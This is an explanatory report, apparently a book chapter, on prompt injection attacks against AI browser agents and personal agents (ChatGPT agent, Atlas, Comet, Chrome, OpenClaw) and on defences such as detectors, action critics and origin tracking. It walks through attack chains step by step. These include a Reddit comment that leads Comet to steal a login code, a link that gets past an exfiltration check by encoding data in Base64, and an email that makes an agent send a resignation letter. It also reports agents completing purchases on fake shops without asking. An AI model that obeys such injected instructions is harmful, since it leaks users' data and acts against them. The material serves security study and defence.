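| Attack in the visual browser | Original Operator | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
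|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| Fetching private data and sending it out | 42% | 25% | 33% |

Rehberger's typing attack is an example of the last kind. The new agent fell for such attacks a third of the time, less often than the original Operator but more often than the later version. It improved most at ignoring irrelevant instructions, the least dangerous of the three kinds.

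In another test, the agent resisted 99.5% of attacks, the best result in the card. That test used the text browser and synthetic examples from OpenAI, while the visual-browser tests drew on scenarios from red-teaming, in which people looked for weaknesses. As with Claude, the source of the attacks made a large difference to the result.

All these figures are for the model alone. OpenAI kept the confirmations, the monitors and Watch Mode, and added restrictions that did not depend on the model's judgement. It disabled ChatGPT's memory so that an injection could not be used to steal information from it, and limited the terminal's internet requests mainly to images and certain datasets.

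The agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, about as often as both versions of Operator. For payments, changes to file permissions and high-stakes messages, the rate was at least 99.9%. Confirmation helps most with these actions, but a typing attack could still avoid all of them.

Several security organisations had tested the agent by attacking it before its release. OpenAI did not publish their methods because it didn't want to help future attackers. This made it hard for outsiders to judge how thorough the testing had been, or whether published attacks such as Rehberger's had shaped it.

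### Atlas and its first critics

Atlas, which OpenAI launched on 21 October 2025, put the agent in the user's own browser. OpenAI offered a logged-out mode and warned that its safeguards would not eliminate every risk.

Willison found the risks of browser agents "insurmountably high" and did not intend to trust any of them until security researchers had tested them thoroughly. As far as he could see, the main defence was for users to watch the agent constantly. In a second post, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) complained that OpenAI had mostly referred readers to its July system card for details of its defences, a card that described an agent in a remote browser.

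Security researchers soon published attacks on Atlas, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. In the best-known demonstrations, a few words in a Google Doc changed the browser's behaviour. These were proofs of concept with mostly harmless effects, and they used a mechanism that Greshake and colleagues had described in 2023. But they showed that, nine months after Operator's launch and with much more at stake, OpenAI's defences could still fail against simple attacks.

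Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, responded on Twitter the day after the launch. Willison called it the most detail he had seen. Stuckey recommended logged-out mode for any task that didn't require the user's accounts. The browser company Brave had made a similar recommendation in August, to separate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing. Stuckey thought logged-in mode was best for narrow tasks, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, on very trusted sites. On sensitive sites, Watch Mode would pause the agent unless the user kept the tab open in front of them.

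A post of the same title on the security blog mbgsec (2025) praised logged-out mode but asked whether people would use it "when logged in mode is right there". Logged-out mode removes much of the appeal of Atlas, which is that the agent can use the accounts a person already has open.

Another weakness of Stuckey's advice about trusted sites is that strangers write much of the text on reputable services such as Gmail, GitHub and Google Docs. A user who trusts the companies behind these services may still have no reason to trust a message on them. Rehberger had delivered his attack on Operator through a GitHub issue, and Li and colleagues had used Reddit against Claude because the agent trusted the site.

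### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

By December 2025, OpenAI had built an AI model to find injections before outsiders did. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and is rewarded for those that work. The attacker practised against the browser agent in a loop:

1. The attacker proposes an injection, such as the text of an email.
2. It sends the injection to a simulator, which works out how the agent would behave if it encountered that text.
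3. The simulator returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker uses the trace to revise the injection and runs the simulation again.
5. After several rounds, it commits to a final attack, and training reinforces the strategies that succeed.

The attacker uses the traces to refine individual injections, and training makes it better at writing injections in general.

The trace is useful because an attack can fail for many reasons. The agent may never have noticed the injection, may have recognised the attack and ignored it, or may have tried to obey and made a mistake 30 steps later. If the simulator reported only failure, the attacker would have to guess which had happened.

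OpenAI expects to have an advantage over real attackers because it does not show outsiders the agent's full reasoning. Attackers can still test attacks on the product, as Rehberger did, but they learn less from each attempt.

Reinforcement learning suits this problem because an attack may take many steps before anyone can tell whether it has worked. Most earlier automated attacks had simple goals, such as making a model print certain words or call one tool. OpenAI's attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in reports from outside researchers.

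In OpenAI's example, an attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. During this task, the agent finds the email, treats its instructions as authoritative, and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

OpenAI's account of this attack does not mention a confirmation request. If one appeared, a user expecting an out-of-office message might have approved it without reading closely.

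OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks, concentrating on those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the traces to improve the monitors and the model's standing instructions. If criminals began using a new technique, OpenAI could add it to the same process and train against it.

The post is good evidence that the automated attacker found weaknesses people had missed. But it contains no attack success rates from before or after the update, so it doesn't show how much safer Atlas became. Anthropic had published such rates for its own browser agent a month earlier.

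### A problem like fraud

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, much like scams and social engineering, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It hoped instead to keep making attacks harder and more expensive.

The Decoder objected to comparing prompt injection with scams, arguing that this shifts responsibility to users or suggests that it's acceptable for agents to be fooled because people are too. In its view, prompt injection is a technical flaw that OpenAI has to fix. It argued that using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify until then.

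The objection is persuasive because OpenAI chose to release the product and controls how it works, whereas no manufacturer is responsible for a person who falls for a scam. But OpenAI's responsibility for the flaw does not mean that a complete fix exists, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had just argued that one may never be found. The practical question is then how much harm a successful injection can do.

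In March 2026, OpenAI published *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026), which compared an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, and training won't enable the worker to detect every lie, so the employer also limits the size of refunds to reduce the loss when a lie succeeds.

Outside researchers reported an attack in 2025 that shows why detection is difficult. An email about a company restructuring listed ordinary tasks, then claimed that the reader's AI assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve an employee's details. It included an instruction for the assistant to submit the employee's name and address to a purported compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee process.

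The email contains no obvious attempt to override the user. OpenAI argues that a filter that classifies text as malicious or normal will usually miss such attacks, because detecting them is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

OpenAI instead looks for combinations of a source and a sink. A source is a way for the attacker to influence the agent, such as an email. A sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link that carries private data. Willison's reasoning about the lethal trifecta is much the same.

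One of the resulting defences, Safe Url, tries to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. Operator's warnings were generic and did not show the user what would be sent.

In Atlas, OpenAI applied the mechanism to navigations and bookmarks. OpenAI's description of it does not mention text typed into a page, which Rehberger had used to extract data from Operator, although other safeguards might catch that. OpenAI cited one of Rehberger's posts from April 2023 as an example of early injection. This citation and the restructuring email are direct evidence that outside research had informed OpenAI's thinking, although they don't show which attack led to which defence.

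### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode, the company's strictest protection, on 13 February 2026 for organisations, including companies and schools. This optional setting disables features an attacker could use to steal data. It is deterministic and does not depend on detecting an attack, because fixed rules in the software enforce the restrictions whatever the model has been persuaded to do.

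Web browsing, for example, uses only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an injection can't send data out in a web address the way Rehberger's plugin attack did. An injection in a stored page can still make the model give the user a false answer.

On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began extending the setting to personal accounts. By then, the setting limited or turned off live web access, images in responses, deep research, live connections to other services, file downloads and Agent Mode, the product's name for ChatGPT agent. The restriction on images closes the leak that Rehberger reported in 2023.

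In Lockdown Mode, OpenAI turns a feature off entirely when it can't give strong guarantees that data will stay safe. Agent Mode was among the features it restricted, which makes this a severe solution for people who want to use an agent. OpenAI does not think most people need Lockdown Mode and recommends it for those at higher risk, such as executives and security teams.

Administrators can keep some apps available in Lockdown Mode for employees who need them to work, and can choose which actions each app may take. Each exception may reopen a route for data theft, so the protection depends partly on how carefully administrators choose.

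OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels on certain features in ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding tool Codex. Each label explains what access the user is about to grant and when granting it is appropriate. OpenAI intends to remove each label once its defences have reduced the risk enough for general use.

By June 2026, OpenAI had merged Operator into ChatGPT agent and added the labels and Safe Url to Atlas. Agent Mode was still part of ChatGPT. In September, OpenAI added Dots, always-on personal agents that run on its GPT-6 Astra model.

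### GPT-Red and the newer models

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced the company's next automated attacker, which was not limited to the browser. OpenAI explained that human red-teaming could not keep up with the models and that the newest ones had already saturated common tests. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which models train by competing with each other. It earned a reward whenever it made a defending model violate a higher-priority instruction, and OpenAI used its successful attacks to train GPT-5.6.

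GPT-Red also worked against Vendy, an agent that ran a physical vending machine in an OpenAI office. It got Vendy to lower its prices, sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

Training against GPT-Red made some attacks much less effective. One technique, Fake Chain-of-Thought, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The name suggests that the injection imitates the model's own reasoning, which would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge text more by how it sounds than by its label.

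About 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the attacker was the user, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks, which reached the model through a tool or other outside content, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a further improvement and included an outside test by Gray Swan. Its 1,810 attacks came from Gray Swan's public competitions and covered programming, computer use and other tools. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported OpenAI's October result for another model in the family. In the table, the resistance rates from OpenAI's own tests have again become attack success rates:

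| Model | OpenAI's test, indirect attacks | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | – |

The attack success rate fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra by a factor of 18 in OpenAI's test and by a factor of about three in Gray Swan's. Some of the difference may arise because Gray Swan counts a scenario as broken if any of 15 attempts works.

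Another likely reason is that OpenAI's own test used attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker it had trained Astra against. For its tests of jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules, OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It mentions no such precaution for injections. Gray Swan's result is therefore the better guide to what outsiders can do, and 8.5% still gives a persistent attacker a reasonable chance.

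Astra's score may not be typical of the GPT-6 family. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Sol almost 14 times as often as against Astra. OpenAI published the system card for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November 2026.

Better models have made confirmations less important, at least for preventing mistakes. OpenAI tested the models in realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases. Giving it a policy on when to ask the user reduced this to 8.0%. The same policy reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

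A test that OpenAI designed for a different purpose produced a much higher failure rate than either injection test. It gave models a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where other agents appeared to have left instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, although GPT-Red's indirect attacks had succeeded against the same model less than 4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra read or used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

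## Perplexity's Comet browser

Perplexity, an AI search company, released the Comet browser on 9 July 2025, three months before OpenAI released Atlas. Comet's assistant sits in a sidebar and can read the open page, search the browsing history, and click and type on websites as the user would. The *Comet* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted by MIT, quotes Perplexity's offer to handle "everything that can be delegated", from inboxes to personal finances.

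Comet's agent worked in the browser where its users were already logged in to their email and bank, whereas OpenAI had run Operator in a remote browser and developers usually ran Claude's computer use in a container. In August 2025, Comet was the only publicly available browser that clicked links and completed tasks by itself, according to *Scamlexity*, a report by Guardio, which sells protection against online scams. Reviewers for the AI Agent Index never saw Comet stop to ask for approval, and they found no published safety evaluation.

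### The same-origin policy

A browser holds a person's logins for many sites at once, so it has to stop those sites from reading one another's data. It does this with the same-origin policy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define the origin of a web page w as

o(w) = (scheme, host name, port number)

where the scheme is usually http or https. A script on one page can read data from another page only if all three parts match. Even the http and https versions of the same page have different origins. Without this rule, a script on any website could read the inbox open in the next tab.

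The policy does not restrict people. A user can copy an address from an email and paste it into a shop's order form because the browser treats the action as intentional.

An agent moves data between sites much as a person does. It reads a page on one site, keeps the text in its history, and types some of it into another site. No script on one site has read data from the other, so the browser's same-origin policy doesn't block the transfer. But if the agent follows an attacker's instructions on the second page about what to type, the attacker gets data that the policy would have kept from a script.

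### An audit before the launch

Perplexity had seen this happen before it released Comet. It had hired Trail of Bits to attack the browser, and in April 2025 the testers stole email from Gmail when the user did nothing more than ask for a summary of a web page. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes five versions of the attack. One of them never mentioned Gmail:

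1. The page claims that its text is in three fragments and gives the agent their addresses.
2. The first address redirects to Gmail, and the agent reads the inbox as if it were part of the article.
3. The page tells the agent to combine the fragments by opening another address with their contents added to it. This delivers the email to the attacker's server.

A script could have opened the same redirect, but the same-origin policy would have stopped it from reading the inbox.

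Other versions used a fake CAPTCHA, security check or message from the user. A fake system warning, which threatened to shut the agent down for poor performance, worked only because it contained three accidental spelling mistakes. When Trail of Bits corrected them, the agent recognised the warning as a fraud.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credits the audit with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". The fixes can't have been very general, because 16 days after the launch an outside researcher found another attack that started with a request for a summary. Because of the audit, Perplexity knew about the problem when it released the browser. But Trail of Bits didn't publish its findings until February 2026, so the audit doesn't count as research that anticipated Comet, since nobody outside the two companies could learn from it before then.

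### A comment on Reddit

The outside researcher was Artem Chaikin of Brave, a rival browser company that was developing its own agent and had been looking at how others worked. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, traces the flaw to how Comet handled requests to summarize a page. Comet sent part of the page to the model without distinguishing the page's text from the user's instructions.

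Their demonstration took over the user's Perplexity account:

1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it.
2. The user opens the Reddit post and clicks Comet's button for summarising the page.
3. Comet reads the comment, opens the user's Perplexity account page and finds their email address.
4. It goes to a Perplexity login page and enters the address, so that Perplexity emails the user a one-time code. The attacker's link has an extra dot at the end of the site's name. The browser treats this as a different site, where the user isn't logged in.
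5. Comet opens Gmail, where the user is logged in, and reads the code.
6. It replies to the Reddit comment with the email address and the code, and the attacker uses them to log in.

The user did nothing after clicking the button. The attacker only had to be able to post a Reddit comment and didn't need a bug in Reddit or Gmail. Rehberger had stolen email through ChatGPT plugins in much the same way in 2023, but his victim had to have connected Gmail to ChatGPT. A Comet user only had to be logged in to Gmail in the same browser.

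Chaikin found the flaw on 25 July 2025 and reported it that day. Perplexity released a fix two days later, but Brave tested it on 28 July and found it incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish, and on 13 August the flaw appeared to be patched. Brave published on 20 August. It then retested Comet, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack, and added a note to the post.

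Perplexity's head of communications, however, said "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked with Brave to repair it, according to PPC Land. Both statements could be true if Perplexity had blocked the particular attack and Brave had found a variation that still worked.

### Brave's advice and its own agent

Chaikin and Sahib proposed four protections:

- The browser should separate the user's instructions from the page's content before sending them to the model, and always treat the content as untrusted.
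- It should check every action the model proposes against what the user asked for.
- It should ask the user before any sensitive action, such as sending an email.
- It should keep agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing, so that nobody starts a powerful agent by accident.

Brave planned to offer similar abilities to nearly 100 million users through its own assistant, Leo. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, suggested that this put Brave in a poor position to criticize others. He objected mainly to the first protection, because in almost three years nobody had found a convincing way to make a model distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. He strongly suspected that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed" and that nobody could build one safely.

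The objection is weaker against the other three protections. Chaikin and Sahib themselves warned that a model's output could still be unsafe after the model had read an untrusted page, however clearly the browser marked the text. Their fourth protection would have stopped the Reddit attack even if the model had accepted the comment's instructions, because a tool that only summarises pages doesn't need to open Gmail. It wouldn't help a user who wanted an agent to read a web page and then write an email about it, which is the kind of work people buy these browsers for.

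Brave's Shivan Kaul Sahib replied on Hacker News that the company knew about CaMeL, a research design that puts a protective layer around the model, meant to keep the system secure even when an attacker has taken it over. Willison considered CaMeL the most credible approach he had seen.

### Screenshots

Brave published a second report, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, on 21 October 2025, the day OpenAI launched Atlas. Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. Chaikin and Sahib wrote instructions on an image in faint blue on yellow, which a person would hardly see. Comet extracted the text and treated it as part of the user's question. In the demonstration, the user asked who the author was, and the hidden text made Comet look up the user's email address and add it to a link to another site. A filter that checked only the page's text could have missed the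 instructions.

They also attacked Fellou, another agentic browser. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden text but treated visible page text as trusted input. Telling it to visit the attacker's page, without asking for a summary, was enough to make it open Gmail and send out the subject line of the latest email. Brave had also found a flaw in a third product, Opera Neon, but delayed disclosing the flaw at Opera's request.

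After these findings, Brave described indirect prompt injection as a "systemic challenge" for AI browsers and said agentic browsing would remain "inherently dangerous" until the whole category became safer. Willison noted that the report didn't make clear whether Perplexity or Fellou had fixed the flaws.

### Links, documents and fake shops

The security company LayerX attacked Comet by putting instructions in a link rather than in a web page. Perplexity lets people start a conversation by opening a link that contains their question. LayerX's link also included a setting that made the assistant search its memory of the user's past activity instead of the web. When the user clicked the link, the assistant collected emails or calendar entries and sent them to LayerX's server.

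Perplexity had a check to stop the assistant from sending out sensitive data. LayerX got past it by telling the assistant to first convert the data to Base64, a common encoding that writes text as letters and digits. Protections aimed at web page content would not have helped, because the instructions were placed where the user's question normally goes.

LayerX reported the attack on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could find no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable", a response The Hacker News (2025) also reported in October. That verdict is hard to reconcile with a demonstration in which one click exposed a user's email. Perplexity did reassess another report that month, raising the flaw's severity after the first disclosure. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) describes how that flaw let hidden prompts, including some in Google documents, make Comet show phishing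 links.

Two of Guardio's tests used ordinary scams without prompt injection. In the first, the researchers built a fake Walmart shop with an AI website builder and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. Comet sometimes refused or asked the user to finish the purchase, but in other runs it filled in the saved address and card number and completed the order without asking. Guardio did not report how many runs ended each way. In the second test, the researchers posed as a Wells Fargo investment manager in an email from a newly created ProtonMail address. Comet followed the email's link to a real phishing site and helped the user fill in the login form.

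In both tests, Comet was doing what its user had asked, so perfectly separating instructions from page content would have made no difference. The user also lost the chance to notice the odd sender address or the fake shop. Guardio's third test did use an injection. Invisible text beside a CAPTCHA described it as "AI-friendly" and said Comet could solve it by clicking a button, which downloaded a harmless file. Rehberger had tried a similar trick on Claude three months earlier.

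### BrowseSafe

The paper *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*, published in October 2025, cites Brave's attack as a reason to build a tool that generates prompt injections and tests them on an agent in a live browser.

Perplexity published its own research, *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz, Polley and colleagues, 2025), in November. The paper presents a set of 14,719 web pages for training and testing injection detectors, based on 100,000 anonymised observations from a browser agent with millions of users. Older test sets mostly used short, obvious injections. The BrowseSafe pages were as cluttered as real ones, and even the pages without injections contained features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields and hidden text for screen readers.

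Average accuracy across more than 20 detection models, with attacked and clean pages weighted equally, fell from 90.2% on pages with no distracting features to 81.2% on pages with three. Accuracy also fell when the attacker avoided telltale phrases, from 84.9% for blunt commands to 74.6% for disguised ones. Hidden text was easier to detect than visible text that matched the rest of the page, so an attacker who hides an injection from people may make it more obvious to a detector.

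Perplexity trained its own detector on three quarters of the pages. The detector had an F1 score of 90.4% on the rest, according to *BrowseSafe*, Perplexity's page for the released model. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, the company put detection at 91%, compared with 85% for GPT-5 and 35% for PromptGuard-2, a small open-source detector.

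The detector had an advantage in this test because the same process had produced both its training pages and the test pages. When Wang and colleagues later tried it on their own injected pages, it missed 41% to 64% of them, depending on the type of site. It also raised false alarms on 7% to 39% of clean pages. The detector read only text, although Brave had published its screenshot attack a month before.

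### Injections from real websites

In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues replaced most of the invented injections with real ones in *BrowseSafe++*. They started with about 1.15 million pages that a deployed browser agent had read over roughly a year and that a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged. After removing duplicates, they asked three AI models to judge each page twice and kept those that received at least four of six votes. This left 58,036 pages, which further checks reduced to 32,187. These counts don't measure how common injections are on the web as a whole, because the starting pages already looked suspicious.

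The researchers rewrote the page around each injection to protect people's privacy but left the injection itself unchanged. They made a second copy of each page without the injection. Including 6,488 older examples, the set has 38,675 such pairs. Since the two pages in a pair differ only in the injection, a detector trained on them can't succeed by learning that attacked pages tend to be about certain subjects.

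General-purpose models flagged too many clean pages to be practical detectors. GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 score among them, just over 91%, but it flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. At that rate, an agent reading 50 clean pages would stop about seven times. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on the pairs scored 98.3% on HTML pages, with false alarms on 1.35%. Its F1 score was about 93% on other text versions of the pages, and a second detector, trained on screenshots, also scored about 93%. Both detectors had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of data they were trained on.

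Recognising an injection did not guarantee that a model would ignore it. The researchers gave 15 models an ordinary task on each attacked page and separately asked them whether the page contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the model also identified the attack when asked.

The real injections were weak when the researchers simply replayed them. They became much more dangerous when another program rewrote them after each failure, using feedback on what the agent had done. The test covered seven models and 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each task. Results for four of the models were:

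| Model | Original injection | After rewriting | Rewritten, to change the agent's answer | Rewritten, to change files, messages or other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the seven models against the original injections, but an attacker who could keep trying succeeded on almost two thirds of the tasks. Making an agent give a false answer was easier than making it change something. The models were tested in a sandbox, without the confirmations and filters of a finished browser. Chen and colleagues also gave the attacker more feedback than an outsider would normally get, and did not run this test on the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

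### Chrome's answer

Detectors try to recognise the attacker's text. Google also limited which sites its agent could use. Parker (2025) described the design in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, published on 8 December 2025, before the agent's general release. He accepted that the model planning the agent's actions would read hostile text and was "inherently vulnerable" to it.

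Chrome therefore has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each action against the user's goal and can veto it. The Critic receives a description of the proposed action but not the raw content of the web page, so an attacker can't use the page to give it instructions directly. Parker names CaMeL as one of the inspirations.

For each task, another component that doesn't read untrusted pages decides which sites are relevant. Google calls these groups of sites Agent Origin Sets. The agent may only read some of the sites, and may read and act on others. Chrome doesn't show the model anything from an unrelated site, even content in a frame on a page the model is reading. If this component works as intended, a comment like the one in Brave's demonstration can't send the agent to Gmail, because summarising a Reddit page doesn't require Gmail.

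Chrome at first had only a simpler version that tracked a single set of sites where the agent could both read and act. This kept the agent away from unrelated accounts but didn't control how data moved among the sites the task needed.

The other protections include:

- a fixed check that limits web addresses written by the model to known public ones, so that it can't hide private data in a link
- a request for permission before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or uses a saved password
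- a pause before purchases, payments and messages
- a classifier that looks for injections on every page the agent sees

Google offered outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaking through these defences. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) described the Critic and the limits on sites as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

Chrome's design includes much of what Brave had recommended, particularly the check on each action and the confirmations. But Parker doesn't mention Brave or Comet and credits ideas from other sources, so the resemblance isn't evidence that Brave's disclosure influenced Google. He also gives no attack success rates, so Chrome is hard to compare with Claude or Atlas.

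### A same-origin policy for agents

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues from Duke, Stanford and Berkeley proposed tracking the data itself. They first measured how often agentic browsers moved private data between sites. In their main test, the user gives the agent a task involving private information on one site, such as a bank or pharmacy, and then an unrelated task on another, such as replying to a post. The second page contains an injected instruction to write the private information there.

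For the commercial browsers, the researchers ran each combination of ten kinds of private site and five kinds of destination three times by hand, for 150 runs per setup. Comet leaked the data in 92 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Atlas leaked it in 99. The attacks were most reliable on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole page, and they worked there in 87 of 90 runs across the three setups. Most of the study's pages were synthetic, and the agent always had the private data in its history, so the rates don't apply to everyday browsing. On the other hand, a leak counted only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

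Data could also leak without an attacker. The researchers put a private page in a frame on another site's page and asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise everything into a text box. It copied the private data every time. It leaked nothing when it visited the two pages separately and neither contained an injection.

Their remedy, SOPGuard, works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the page's origin.
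2. When the agent produces something new from that data, such as a summary or an average, the model works out which pieces it used, and the result inherits their labels.
3. When the agent is about to write text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, it stops and asks the user.

Suppose a piece of text x draws on data from pages w₁ to wₙ. Its labels are then

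O(x) = {o(w₁), …, o(wₙ)}

and the agent can write x into a page w without asking only if O(x) contains no origin other than o(w). In Brave's attack, the one-time code would carry Gmail's label. Reddit has a different origin, so SOPGuard would stop Comet before it typed the code into a reply. It would also ask at the moment of typing, which Operator didn't do when Rehberger stole data from it.

Labelling everything in the agent's history would be simpler than step 2, but the browser would then ask about nearly every action after the first few sites. The drawback of SOPGuard's more selective method is that it depends on a language model to trace the data. For data from up to ten origins, the labels produced with GPT-5.4 or OpenAI's o3 overlapped with human annotators' labels by at least 95.5% on average.

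In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the rate of violations to zero. Tasks took between 2.07% and 5.79% longer, and the researchers found no significant drop in the agent's performance. However, that rate excludes transfers the user approves. People often want to move data between sites, for instance to send a friend the details of an order, so they will see approval requests during legitimate tasks and may get used to clicking yes.

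SOPGuard runs its check when the agent fills in or types text. An agent can also leak data by opening a web address that contains the data, as in the attack on Fellou and one attack in the Trail of Bits audit, so a complete defence would need to check addresses too. Chrome's rule about known public addresses deals with this kind of leak.

Chrome's design and SOPGuard both rely on knowing where content came from, but a page's origin is only a rough guide to that. Websites load scripts from advertisers and other companies, and the browser treats whatever those scripts write into the page as the site's own. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) found that this hid the source of 58.7% of the third-party elements on 1,270 real pages. Text from an advertiser's script could therefore get past Chrome's rule about unrelated frames. Iqbal, who led the 2023 study of ChatGPT plugins, cites Brave's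 attack and Guardio's fake shop as reasons for the work.

His system, INTACT, records which script created each element and shows the model one element at a time, so that the text of an advertisement can't affect what the agent does with a payment button. In a test on 1,091 pages with injected attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got through INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary agent. Those that got through could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of legitimate tasks. It covers only attacks within a single page, whereas the comment in Brave's demonstration sent Comet through three websites.

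## OpenClaw and the personal agents of 2026

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Peter Steinberger, an independent developer, started it in late 2025, and by the end of January 2026 more than 20,000 installations were visible from the public internet. Meta and OpenAI released their own personal agents, Muse and Dots, in September 2026.

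### A weekend project

Steinberger writes in *Introducing OpenClaw* that the program began as a weekend project called WhatsApp Relay. In November 2025 it became Clawd, a pun on Claude that Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider. He renamed it Moltbot and then OpenClaw, so early security reports use several names for the same program. Two months after he started, it had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, which work roughly like bookmarks, and 2 million people had visited in one week. By early February it had passed 145,000 stars, which Fortune (2026) called a record.

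Stars are a better measure of interest than of use. In June 2026, the magazine Fast Company put the number of systems running OpenClaw at half a million, according to the summary on OpenClaw's *Press* page.

Steinberger built the program essentially alone, with AI agents writing code for him, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*. OpenAI hired him on 14 February 2026, and the project moved to an independent foundation, according to the newsletter article *OpenClaw*. The first wave of security findings came before that, when no large laboratory backed the project.

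### What it could do by default

A program called the Gateway runs continuously on the user's machine and connects the messaging apps to a language model and a set of tools. According to a May 2026 version of OpenClaw's security documentation, the agent can use these tools to run any command, read and write files, use the network, and send messages to anyone if the user has given it WhatsApp access. In the standard set-up for one trusted user, commands run without an approval prompt, which the project says is intentional. A sandbox is available, but the user has to turn it on.

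This gives the agent all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, and *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) points out that it also breaks Meta's Rule of Two.

The default protections mostly control who can reach the agent. The Gateway accepts connections only from the same machine. A stranger who messages the agent receives a pairing code, and the agent doesn't answer until the user approves the code. The project advises users to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to "assume the model can be manipulated".

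The project acknowledges in its documentation that "prompt injection is not solved". It also warns that blocking messages from strangers isn't enough, because an email or web page can carry an attacker's instructions even when only the user can message the agent.

However, the project usually closes reports that show only a prompt injection. To count as a vulnerability, an attack must also get past a login, a policy, a sandbox or some other documented boundary. The default set-up has no sandbox or approval prompt, so even the most serious consequence of an injection, running commands on the user's computer, might not qualify. This is consistent with the project's view that the user chose those settings.

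The advice later changed emphasis. OpenClaw's *Security* page now describes the defaults as conservative, although the ones it lists again concern who can contact the agent. The separate *Prompt injection* page recommends choosing a strong model as the "first and cheapest layer" of defence, with hard limits to protect anything the user could not accept losing.

### Exposed installations

MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, dates the first major finding to 25 January, when a security researcher discovered hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. Through these pages, the researcher could read the passwords and keys for connected services and, by chatting with the agent, get full control of the container it ran in.

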